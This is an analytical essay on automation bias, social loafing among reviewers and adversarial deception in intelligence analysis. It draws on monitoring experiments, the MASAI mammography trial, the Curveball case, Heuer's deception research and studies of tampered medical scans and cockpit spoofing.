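One reason for these disappointing results could be social loafing, the tendency to work less hard on a shared task than alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured effort directly. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant in which software made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes. Participants could check a diagnosis by opening two sets of readings, but they also had to do arithmetic and change coolant. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

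People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. At least one member of each pair checked 125 on average, which was not significantly more than people working alone checked. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a small benefit from a second person. But as the session went on, people with a partner checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more.

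The software in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could only show a loss of effort. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the automation failed, and people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, pairs again did no better than individuals. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort.

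An agency that seldom learns which judgments were wrong can still record whether a reviewer opened the original image, because it doesn't need to know what the vehicle in the image was. But a reviewer can complete every step of a check without paying attention.

That may be what happened in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but it then missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups took their time and searched almost the whole surface of the boards. The researchers suspect that those who followed the robot looked less attentively.

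The same paper describes an experiment that is closer to intelligence review, because one person checked the work after another had finished. Cymek and Manzey had people inspect the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. If supervisors behave the same way, they will be worst at catching the rare mistakes of their best analysts, and will also be bad at catching those of software that is nearly always right.

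In Susan Pinker's column *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, Cymek says that radiologists also slack off when they know somebody has already checked a mammogram. This is an expert's comment, not a measurement. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, she says that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and that researchers need to test skilled workers in their real jobs. People in a laboratory know someone is watching them, so the experiments may understate the problem.

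Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear weapons and power plants. He supposed that each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, two or three people are more reliable than one, but a large enough group is less reliable than one person. The 15% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for an intelligence office, where a report may pass through many more than three people.

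### Double reading and the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI to help find cancers.

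This cut radiologists' reading by 44%, according to interim results described in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A mammogram therefore got little more than one reading on average, instead of two.

AI-supported screening also detected more cancers, but some of them might never have caused harm, so the higher count is not enough to show that the AI helped. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with double reading,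 according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, and found that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a margin they had set in advance. That is impressive for a procedure that needs so much less of radiologists' time, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. AusDoc reported a 12% cut in its headline, but the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 and 52,872 women, imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

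The reductions in particular kinds of interval cancer are based on even smaller numbers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common with AI support. AusDoc gives reductions of 21% for large tumours and 27% for a group of more aggressive subtypes. All three point in a reassuring direction, since a system with a good overall average could still have done harm by missing more of the dangerous cancers.

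The trial compared two whole systems, so it does not show how prone any one radiologist was to automation bias or how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes. The two groups differed in how many radiologists read a mammogram, how the programme chose which mammograms got two readings, and whether the radiologists had the AI's help. No group had one radiologist reading without AI, and none had two radiologists always reading with it, so the trial also can't show how much a second radiologist adds to a first.

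The formula for correlated misses suggests why replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI might work. Two radiologists have similar training and may overlook the same faint tumours. An AI may overlook different ones, which would make its misses less correlated with a radiologist's. This benefit shrinks if the radiologist relies on the AI's marks instead of doing her own search.

If the AI gives too low a score to a mammogram with a cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and the second radiologist who might have caught the mistake under double reading never sees it. In Sweden, the benefits of the AI evidently made up for this weakness. An imagery office that copied the system would send the images with the highest scores to two analysts and the others to one. A launcher under unfamiliar camouflage might get a low score, so only one analyst would look at it.

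### What happens to an intelligence report

American agencies' tradecraft standards go back to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. In it, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence's office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and based on all available sources. The resulting standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. McMahon explains that under them, analysts should, among other things, describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, and say when and why a judgment has changed.

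Supervisors can use these standards to question a draft, and analysts at other agencies can question it when the author coordinates it with them. Suppose a draft says that an army has moved four launchers to a border town, probably for an exercise. A supervisor may ask why the author thinks it is an exercise and not preparation for an attack. An analyst at another agency may have intercepts showing that the supposed launchers are vehicles from a fuel unit.

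The supervisor's question improves the argument, but it won't reveal that the software mislabelled four fuel trucks. She would have to open the images, or ask someone who had, to find that out. The analyst with the intercepts is more likely to catch the mistake, even if he is no more careful than the supervisor, because his evidence did not come through the same software.

Written standards have a similar limitation, because a draft can separate facts from assumptions, discuss alternatives and argue logically while relying on a machine's false summary. The standard on sources could help, because it covers data and methodologies. A reviewer can therefore reasonably ask how the software reached its answer and how accurate it is on images like these. But McMahon notes that the directive does not explicitly discuss the role of technology in analysis. He wants the intelligence agencies to update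 the directive and keep the human analyst responsible for the assessment.

Review is also much better suited to catching commission errors than omission errors. A supervisor who reads a false report of a launcher may catch the error. But if the software fails to mark a launcher and the analyst overlooks it too, there may be no report to review. In double reading, both radiologists see every mammogram, including those in which neither finds anything. Results from double reading therefore don't apply to an agency that reviews only finished reports, however many people sign off on each one.

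### Many reports from one source

People can believe they have independent confirmation when they don't. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nearly all of their information came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence questioned him and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it.

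The mistake got through several layers of review. The claim appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which several agencies had coordinated, and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February. Some officials doubted Curveball, but agencies that had only the reports could compare them and find that they agreed, because they all came from him.

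Counting such reports separately can lead to a very large error. Suppose each of five reports has a 20% chance of being false. The chance that all five are false is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if the reports are independent, but 1 in 5 if they all repeat the same informant's story. An analyst who doesn't know the reports share a source will be far too confident, and so will everyone who reviews her work without knowing it.

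A decision aid could easily cause another failure like Curveball, though none caused the original. Suppose a language model summarises those five reports as "multiple sources confirm" that a factory is making weapons. The original reports may have contained clues that they came from the same person, such as matching dates or an unusual phrase. If the summary leaves these out, the author, her supervisor and an analyst at each of three other agencies will all read the same misleading sentence and approve it without checking whether there was more than one source.

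Agencies can also lose their independence by using the same software. If two agencies separately ask the same model to assess the factory, their answers may be similar because of a flaw in the model. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them had worked from the original reports.

### How colleagues affect trust in a tool

Analysts also influence how much their colleagues trust a machine. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the interviews that he and Harper had conducted with intelligence professionals. Across the 30 incidents the interviewees described, he found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with an AI tool affected the interviewee's trust in it.

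Of these 27 cases, 17 involved things that happened before the person used the tool. In ten, it mattered whether people who did the work had helped design the tool, and in the other seven, it mattered who had labelled or entered the data. One participant lost trust in a system because the analysts who labelled its training data varied in skill and weren't allowed to answer "I don't know". This is a sensible reason for caution, but a reviewer who saw only the system's output could not have discovered it.

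In another four cases, trust depended on whether people who weren't using the AI had reached the same conclusion. One participant gained trust after another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat identified by the AI was in the area. That confirmation is good evidence if the other unit had its own sources. If the unit was only repeating the AI's warning, it added no independent evidence, just as a second report from Curveball would not have corroborated the first.

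Two participants lost trust because their colleagues had become dependent on the AI and could no longer recognise its errors. If they were right, those colleagues would also make poor reviewers. An agency might add a second reviewer as a safeguard just as its potential reviewers were losing the knowledge the job requires.

Another of Dorton's cases shows that a review can come too late. A team needed a month or longer to work out a figure, while the AI produced one much sooner. People "latched on to" the AI's figure without waiting for the team's. When the team found that the AI's figure was wrong, those people had to tell their superiors that they had been mistaken.

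Dorton cautions that some of the cases may only be about how well the AI performed. Still, if colleagues influence one another's trust, an office could come to share an attitude towards a tool. An analyst who knows that her supervisor relies on it may be less inclined to question it, and the supervisor may take her silence to mean she has checked it. They would then be more likely to make the same errors, even though each believes the other is checking independently.

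### What nobody has measured

A reviewer with separate evidence can catch mistakes that the author could not have found through care alone. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a report may also make the author more careful. But their study of Canadian analysts did not compare first drafts with final versions, so the analysts might have been just as accurate before their managers reviewed the reports.

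Even basic descriptions of how people in intelligence agencies work together are incomplete. *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, which outlines planned interviews with analysts, identifies a gap in research on cooperation through the hierarchy of an intelligence community.

To test review, researchers would have to put known machine errors into draft reports, send the drafts through supervisors and other agencies, and record which errors each person caught. They would also need a group of reviewers who worked from the original material without the machine's summary. None of the crew, monitoring or mammography experiments did this with intelligence reports, so the correlation between an analyst's misses and her supervisor's is unknown. If each of them misses 20% of the machine's errors, the supervisor might catch anywhere from none to four-fifths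 of the errors the analyst missed.

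## What changes when an adversary causes the errors?

Unlike a tumour or an engine fault, an army can deliberately exploit weaknesses in an agency's software and act when analysts are paying less attention. If it learns or guesses what the software tends to overlook, it can hide its launchers accordingly, and the software will then make its mistakes on the few images that matter most. The software's average accuracy may hardly change, so that average is a poor guide to how much an analyst should trust the software.

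### Ten weapons among 10,000 sites

Suppose software searches 10,000 sites, 10 of which hold missiles, and correctly classifies 95% of the sites with missiles and 95% of those without. An adversary then finds a way to hide all 10 missile sites from the software.

| | Nobody is hiding anything | The adversary hides all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sites flagged | 9.5 | 0 |
| False flags | about 500 | about 500 |
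| Sites judged correctly | 9,500 | 9,490.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Overall accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points, while detection of the missiles falls to zero. The agency could not detect this from the overall score, even if it later learned the truth about every site. The number of sites the software gets right would typically vary by about √(10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 22 from one batch of 10,000 to the next by chance alone, and hiding the missiles lowers that number by only 9.5 on average. The agency would have to score the missile sites separately, which it can do only for missiles it has found some other way.

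Software can have a high accuracy rate and still miss many targets when targets are rare. But if nobody is hiding the targets, the software's sensitivity, the share of targets it detects, stays roughly the same, and an agency can estimate it from launchers it found in the past. That estimate can be badly wrong against an adversary, because the agency's files contain only the launchers that the adversary failed to hide.

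An adversary also makes it unreliable to multiply the machine error rate by the chance that a person follows an error. Both figures are averages over all cases, but an adversary will look for cases in which the software fails and the analyst has no reason to doubt it. In those cases, both figures could be close to 100%.

The example is extreme, since an army seldom knows exactly what a foreign agency's software misses, and a method that worked on last year's version may fail on this year's. But partial success is also hard to notice, because hiding five of the ten missiles would halve the number the software finds while lowering its overall accuracy by only 0.05 points.

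In one respect, the laboratory experiments on automation bias resemble an adversary's attack more than they resemble ordinary medicine, because the experimenters chose the errors. Lyell and colleagues left the dangerous medicine unmarked and put the warning on a safe one, as an attacker with access to the system might. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and an adversary could build trust the same way before exploiting it. However, the experimenters wanted errors that a careful person could catch, so they left people something reliable to check, such as the gauges in Skitka's experiment. An adversary would try to falsify the gauges too, so people could do worse than they did in these experiments.

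### Why deception usually confirms what people expect

In the standard psychological account of deception, which predates the software, Heuer (1981) argued in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that it is far easier to reinforce what an opponent already believes than to change his mind. People need more evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected. Once they have formed an impression, they fit new information into it and explain away what contradicts it. A general who wants to surprise the enemy should therefore find out where the enemy expects an attack, encourage that belief, and attack somewhere else.

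Contradictory evidence does less damage to a deception plan than one might think. Heuer retells an example from the Second World War. British intelligence had taken control of several German agents and decided to expose one of them, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

In Heuer's view, intelligence analysts are particularly exposed to this because their evidence is ambiguous and arrives in small pieces. No single report is enough to overturn an opinion, and analysts rarely have time to reconsider all the reports together. An empty screen from a detection program gives an analyst especially little reason to reconsider. If she expects no launchers in a valley and the program flags none, the result confirms her expectation, and nothing prompts her to ask whether the program could have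 detected a launcher under the trees there.

Other biases that Heuer describes would make a decision aid's errors more harmful. People tend to accept or reject a source outright, so an analyst who is told that an item has an 80% chance of being accurate may reason as if it were certain. People also overlook missing information. In one experiment, researchers showed people a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system. Some saw a version with branches left out, and even experts failed to notice how much was missing. Heuer concludes that a deceiver has little reason to fear that people will notice what he withholds. This fits the cockpit and clinical experiments, in which people dealt badly with problems the aid had not flagged.

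Beliefs based on false evidence can also persist after the evidence is discredited. In one study, researchers asked volunteers to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were made up, volunteers given high scores rated their own ability at the task higher than those given low scores rated theirs. An agency that discovers a foreign service has been feeding false images to its software can quickly switch the software off, but its analysts may keep the beliefs they formed from those images for much longer.

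Most of this evidence comes from laboratory psychology experiments with ordinary volunteers. Heuer says he successfully repeated several of the experiments with intelligence analysts, but these were informal classroom demonstrations, and he gives no results.

### Whaley's 91%

The historical evidence comes from Barton Whaley, who collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Heuer reports that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone attempted it, and that 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. None of the deceivers kept their secret perfectly, and every victim had some warning, more or less specific, but the warnings seldom helped.

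The 91% probably overstates how often deception works. Historians are drawn to deceptions that lead to disasters like Pearl Harbor, while one that the enemy quickly saw through may appear only in unpublished files. Suppose a historian finds 60 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 91%. If the historian missed another 54 failures, the true rate is 50%. Heuer himself observes that historians pay more attention to successful deceptions, though he still treats Whaley's figures as confirming the psychology.

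The 79% figure is also weaker evidence for Heuer's theory than it looks, because it doesn't show whether deceptions that matched the victim's beliefs succeeded more often than those that did not. It may simply reflect military planners' preference for working with the enemy's beliefs, as manuals recommend.

Another of Whaley's findings is less affected by this problem because it includes mistakes in both directions. In ten cases, the victim obtained a detailed plan of attack beforehand. Five of the plans were fake, and the victims believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the victims dismissed four of them as fakes. They were right about only one plan in ten, when tossing a coin would have made them right about five. Ten cases are very few, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that only the fake plans had been written to be believable.

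If this holds for machine outputs, an analyst should be careful about using plausibility to decide which flags to trust. Plausibility is a reasonable test for accidental errors, since a mistake such as labelling a football pitch as an airfield is easy to spot. But an adversary would try to make a decoy launcher look more convincing than the real one.

### Exploiting trust and exploiting distrust

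An adversary can exploit an analyst's trust in her software by hiding things from the software, so that nothing on her screen gives her a reason to look for them. This works better when the software has a better record. An analyst who opens every image because she thinks the software is useless is hard to deceive this way, but she will get through far fewer images.

An adversary exploits distrust by setting off false alarms until people stop responding. Heuer expects staff in watch offices, who look for signs of attack, to overestimate the chance of whatever they watch for, which makes it very hard to persuade them that nothing is happening. An adversary may find it easier to provoke them into several alerts when it plans no attack, so that they and the people they warn are more sceptical of the next one.

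An adversary can also use false alarms to take up an analyst's time, even if they deceive nobody. In the example above, an analyst who spends half a minute on each of about 510 flags needs a little over four hours. If the adversary adds enough decoys to produce another 510 flags, she can open only half of the total in the same time. She will then miss about half of the missiles the software found, even if she recognises every decoy she opens.

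Decoys and hidden launchers require opposite changes to the software's threshold for a flag. Raising the threshold to reject decoys makes it easier to hide a real launcher, while lowering it to catch hidden launchers means more decoys get flagged. Unlike a disease, an adversary can also switch between the two methods when it sees how the agency reacts.

### Egypt, India and Ukraine

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Egypt had repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal and called up reserves during them. It presented its build-up that autumn as another exercise. Israel had raised its readiness in the spring, at considerable expense, but no attack followed. Egypt's exercises are the best-known example of exploiting distrust, since the same signs had appeared many times without a war.

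Israeli analysts also assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had gained air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone, which made the exercises easy to explain. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes this assumption, known as the "conceptzia". It made Israel's reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations look unimportant, and the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, treated it as a central cause. The effects of the assumption and the exercises are hard to separate because each made the other more convincing.

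American analysts did no better. According to Heuer, a later American review found that they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced their own reports in "assembly line fashion". Day-to-day comparison makes a gradual build-up hard to notice. Software that reports only changes since the last image could have the same weakness.

Suppose an alert system had monitored the canal and correctly reported 20 concentrations of troops, none of which led to a war. The same calculation as for ten correct answers from a classifier gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance that the next one would lead to war. That is high enough to take seriously, and the calculation assumes that the 21st concentration is like the other 20. Egypt's plan depended on making its preparations for war look like another exercise, so no number of harmless exercises could have shown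 that the next one would be harmless.

Four years later, Israeli military intelligence made the opposite mistake. When Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced in November 1977 that he intended to visit Jerusalem, its analysts judged that the offer was most likely a deception to hide preparations for an attack. Sadat did visit, and Egypt and Israel later made peace.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are closer to the problem an analyst faces with a detection program, because India had learned what American satellites could see. In 1995, the United States spotted preparations at the Pokhran test site in Rajasthan, showed Indian officials some of the evidence, and pressed India to call off a test. In 1998, the Indian teams did much of their work at night and kept the site looking normal when satellites passed. The CIA gave no warning before the first explosions on 11 May.

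American expectations also contributed to the failure. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said that intelligence officials and policymakers had assumed India's new government would behave as Americans would in its place. The government's party had openly promised to make India a nuclear power. Better images alone might therefore not have prevented the failure.

The 1995 success probably made American satellites less useful in 1998. When a radiologist finds a tumour, the next patient's tumour doesn't become harder to find. But an intelligence agency that acts on a discovery may reveal how it made the discovery, which can make its past successes a worse guide to the future.

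In Ukraine, both sides have used decoys on a large scale, mostly to attract fire. Ukrainian officials told John Hudson of the *Washington Post* that wooden models of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks (*Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system*, 2022). Russian drones had detected the models and transmitted their locations. Ukrainian officials had an interest in making the decoys sound effective, but an American diplomat told Hudson that Russia had claimed to destroy more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

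That claim suggests a problem with feedback. A drone crew that reports a launcher, sees a missile strike it and records a hit has apparently confirmed its identification. Software trained on such records would learn to classify wooden models as launchers, and tests using the same kind of records would count those errors as correct.

Russian crews have covered parked bombers with tyres. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this can make it difficult for image-recognition software to identify an aircraft. A person looking at the same image still sees a bomber. The wooden launcher fools both the drone operator and the software, so a human check offers much less protection against it. How much an agency gains from having analysts look at the images therefore depends on the kind of deception it faces.

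These cases are evidence that states go to great trouble to falsify what analysts see and adapt to the collection methods used against them. None of the cases measures automation bias. No AI was involved in 1973 or 1998, and Hudson's account does not establish whether software or people picked out the wooden launchers.

### Tampered medical scans

Most of the well-known experiments on automation bias in medicine and aviation did not cover deception by an adversary. But computer security researchers have tested what radiologists do when somebody alters the scan.

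In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 lung CT scans. Software had added fake cancers to 30 scans and removed real ones from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer. The radiologists did not know about the tampering or the purpose of the experiment, and spent about ten minutes on each scan.

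The radiologists were correct in 59 of 60 readings of genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with planted cancers, but in only 9 of 90 readings of scans from which cancers had been removed. They thought a third of the planted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise near one removed cancer. An agency that had tested these radiologists only on genuine scans would have judged them highly accurate.

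Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, asking them to identify real cancers, planted cancers, and places where a cancer had been removed. After the warning, planted cancers fooled the radiologists 70% of the time, down from about 99%, but removals still fooled them 90% of the time. They identified only 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal at 5 of 23 untouched places.

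The difference resembles the one between false flags and missing flags. To detect a removal, a radiologist has to notice something wrong within a large amount of healthy-looking tissue. Similarly, an imagery analyst would have to find signs that a launcher had been removed from an image of a seemingly empty field. However, the experiment included only three radiologists, and the trial in which they were warned was small.

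*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether altered mammograms would fool both a diagnostic AI and radiologists. The alterations changed the AI's answer on 69.1% of the mammograms it had originally classified correctly. The AI was wrong more often when cancer had been removed from the image (42 of 44) than when it had been added (209 of 319).

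Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether mammograms were real or altered. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Spotting tampering was their only task, so a radiologist looking for cancer would presumably notice fewer altered images.

The specialists also doubted genuine images. Zhou and colleagues showed them 100 real mammograms without saying whether any were fake. Two specialists recognised about nine in ten as real, but the other three did much worse, and one recognised only 60%. The specialists later studied 100 pairs of real and altered images to learn the differences. Two of the five, the most experienced, were significantly worse at recognising real mammograms afterwards.

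Newer image generators can produce a whole X-ray. *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. At first they did not know this, and only 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) recognised that any synthetic images were present, according to *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (ReachMD, 2026). Once they knew, they correctly classified 75% of the images in one set and 70% in another.

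Healthcare in Europe reports that individual scores on the first set ranged from 58% to 92% and that experience made no difference. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) adds that specialists in bones and muscles did significantly better than other radiologists. Knowing the subject of an image may therefore matter more than years of practice. If that is also true of satellite images, the analyst most likely to spot a fabricated launcher is one who has studied that type of launcher.

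| Experiment | Before people knew about fakes | When they were looking for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues, 3 radiologists | Planted cancers fooled them in 89 of 90 readings, removals in 81 of 90 | Planted cancers fooled them 70% of the time, removals 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 5 radiologists | Not tested | They spotted 29% to 71% of altered images |
| Synthetic X-rays, 17 radiologists | 7 of the 17 noticed that some images were synthetic | They classified 70% to 75% of all images correctly |

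At least half of the images in these experiments were fake. In a hospital or an imagery office, nearly all images would presumably be genuine, so most suspicions of tampering would be false, just as most flags are false when targets are rare.

The radiologists in these experiments also had no decision aid to over-rely on, so the experiments do not measure automation bias. They test the usual safeguard against a bad aid, which is to look at the image. If somebody has altered the image, the software, the person checking it and any second reader will tend to make the same mistake. In the experiment by Mirsky and colleagues, a cancer-detection program was also fooled by all 30 scans with planted cancers. A radiologist who distrusted the program and read every scan carefully would still have agreed with it almost every time.

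### False warnings in the cockpit

An aviation experiment comes closer to this question because professionals used decision aids and an attacker chose the errors. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator. They simulated attacks on the warning systems for mid-air collisions and approaching ground, and on the radio signals that guide an aircraft to the runway.

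All three attacks disrupted the flights. Pilots made avoidance manoeuvres, broke off landings and diverted to other airports, and they came to distrust the systems under attack. In 38% of cases they switched the system off entirely. An attacker could therefore have succeeded without causing a crash, for example by getting pilots to turn off their own collision warning.

Switching off may have been reasonable. A pilot who can see the ground, knows her height and keeps hearing a false terrain warning has good reason to silence it. Her reliance is well calibrated at that moment, but she is unprotected if a true warning follows. An analyst who mutes a tool because of decoys runs the same risk, but she cannot check the alerts by direct observation as the pilot can.

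Since about 2023, airline pilots have faced something similar on ordinary flights. Military forces near several conflicts broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, a practice called spoofing, which can cause an aircraft's systems to miscalculate its position. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated in its report *GPS Spoofing* (2024) that the number of affected flights rose from about 300 a day early that year to about 1,500 a day by August. Some aircraft gave false terrain warnings at cruising height, well after leaving the affected area. In 2023, a business jet over Iraq drifted about 80 nautical miles off its route and nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission. Its crew realised something was wrong when the autopilot began turning left and right.

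So aviation does have a partial counterpart to denial and deception. When a foreign military spoofs an aircraft's navigation signals, the system displays a false position as if it were correct, and the pilots have to decide whether to believe it. But the forces doing this are mostly trying to confuse drones and missiles, not nearby airliners, and they have not studied what the crew expects to see. The crew can also ask an air traffic controller where they are and get a reliable answer within a minute. An analyst who suspects that a foreign army has manipulated her software's output has no comparable source to ask.

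For intelligence work, the avionics experiment is therefore good evidence of how professionals react to repeated false warnings, but not much use for understanding well-prepared deception. The tampered scans are more useful for that because they contain convincing false evidence, but there was no warning system that people could have come to trust.

### Deception is older than software

Every case in Whaley's collection happened without AI, so a sceptic can fairly ask what software adds to the problem. An analyst in 1973 could misread an exercise without it. If deception exploits human expectations, using software for some of the searching might even help. An image classifier's output doesn't depend on expectations about whether Egypt will attack without air superiority, so it will mark tanks at the canal as readily the twentieth time as the first.

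Heuer discusses a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the 1973 war. In all five, analysts had specific signs of preparation but discounted them because they conflicted with broader assumptions about the enemy. In such cases, the harmful error would be to reject a machine's correct alert. Warning analysts about automation bias could then make matters worse by giving them another respectable reason to ignore an alert they already found hard to believe.

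Heuer's objection to Ben-Zvi also applies to software. Ben-Zvi looked only at attacks that happened, and left out the occasions when analysts correctly dismissed alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff. Giving more weight to such signs would produce more warnings of real attacks and more false alarms. If software reports every concentration of troops, the analyst still has to work out what the troops are for.

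A language model that summarises reports is less neutral than an image classifier. Graves points out that it determines what gets attention before an analyst starts reasoning about the evidence. It may leave out some reports and present the uncertainty in a particular way. If it uses the office's earlier assessments, it could also repeat their assumptions, and a modern conceptzia would then appear in the summary as well as in the analyst's thinking. Graves offers this as an analogy with 1973 and cites no case in which it has happened.

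Software also changes the scale of a successful deception. Analysts differ in what they overlook, so a camouflage net that fools one may not fool another. If every imagery office uses the same program, a technique that hides a launcher from it in one place is likely to hide launchers everywhere, including in archived images. But a software update can quickly defeat the technique, while the habits of a whole profession are harder to change.

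More practically, agencies have several kinds of sensor. A wooden launcher may look real in a photograph but give off no heat and send no radio signals. Suppose a decoy passes as real on a camera 80% of the time, on a heat sensor 50% and on a radio receiver 50%. If these results are independent, it passes on all three only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. An adversary who knows about all three sensors will try to make their readings agree, which costs more and creates more chances for mistakes. Using several kinds of sensor is probably the best protection against decoys, and a hospital with a single altered scan has no similar check unless it takes another scan.

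However, it matters how an office combines the sensors. A program that reports the majority reading would still report a launcher if a decoy fooled the camera and the radio receiver but not the heat sensor. An analyst who sees only the combined answer would never learn that the sensors disagreed, which was the best clue to the decoy. The sensors also have to be separate sources, unlike three reports from one informant.

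Heuer doubted that more collection would do much against deception. He cites experiments in which extra information made people more confident but generally no more accurate, because they interpreted it to fit what they already thought. He allows that some information can settle a question. A heat reading from a suspected decoy could do so, but a hundred more photographs of troops near the canal would not have shown what Egypt intended. Extra sensors should therefore help most with identifying objects and least with judging plans, where the deceptions of 1973 and 1998 did much of their damage.

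A human source might know the adversary's plans. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that informants will become more valuable as AI spreads false material, because an agency can test an informant's reliability over time and use his reports to corroborate its technical collection. But Mulligan also describes how an informant who has lost his access can use a language model to keep inventing plausible reports. The informant can now also make convincing fake photographs and documents, which used to require an intelligence service's help. If an analyst distrusts a faked satellite image and asks such an informant about it, he could give her a fabricated report that agrees with the image.

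## Which countermeasures would still work in an intelligence agency?

An agency could adopt two remedies from medicine and aviation without knowing what an adversary is hiding. Analysts can practise with a tool that sometimes fails, and they can judge a case before seeing the tool's advice. Holding analysts accountable for accuracy is harder because somebody has to know the right answer. Confidence scores and explanations usually come from the tool itself, so they help least when an adversary has caused it to give a wrong answer.

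### Practising with a tool that fails

Warnings alone do little to reduce automation bias. The students in Skitka's study followed most of an automated aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias. But some experiments suggest that people learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it might.

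In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail. During an hour of training, it failed to report two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

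In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the students who had only heard the warning had learned from the first miss.

But the training helped only with missed alarms. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, by contrast, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

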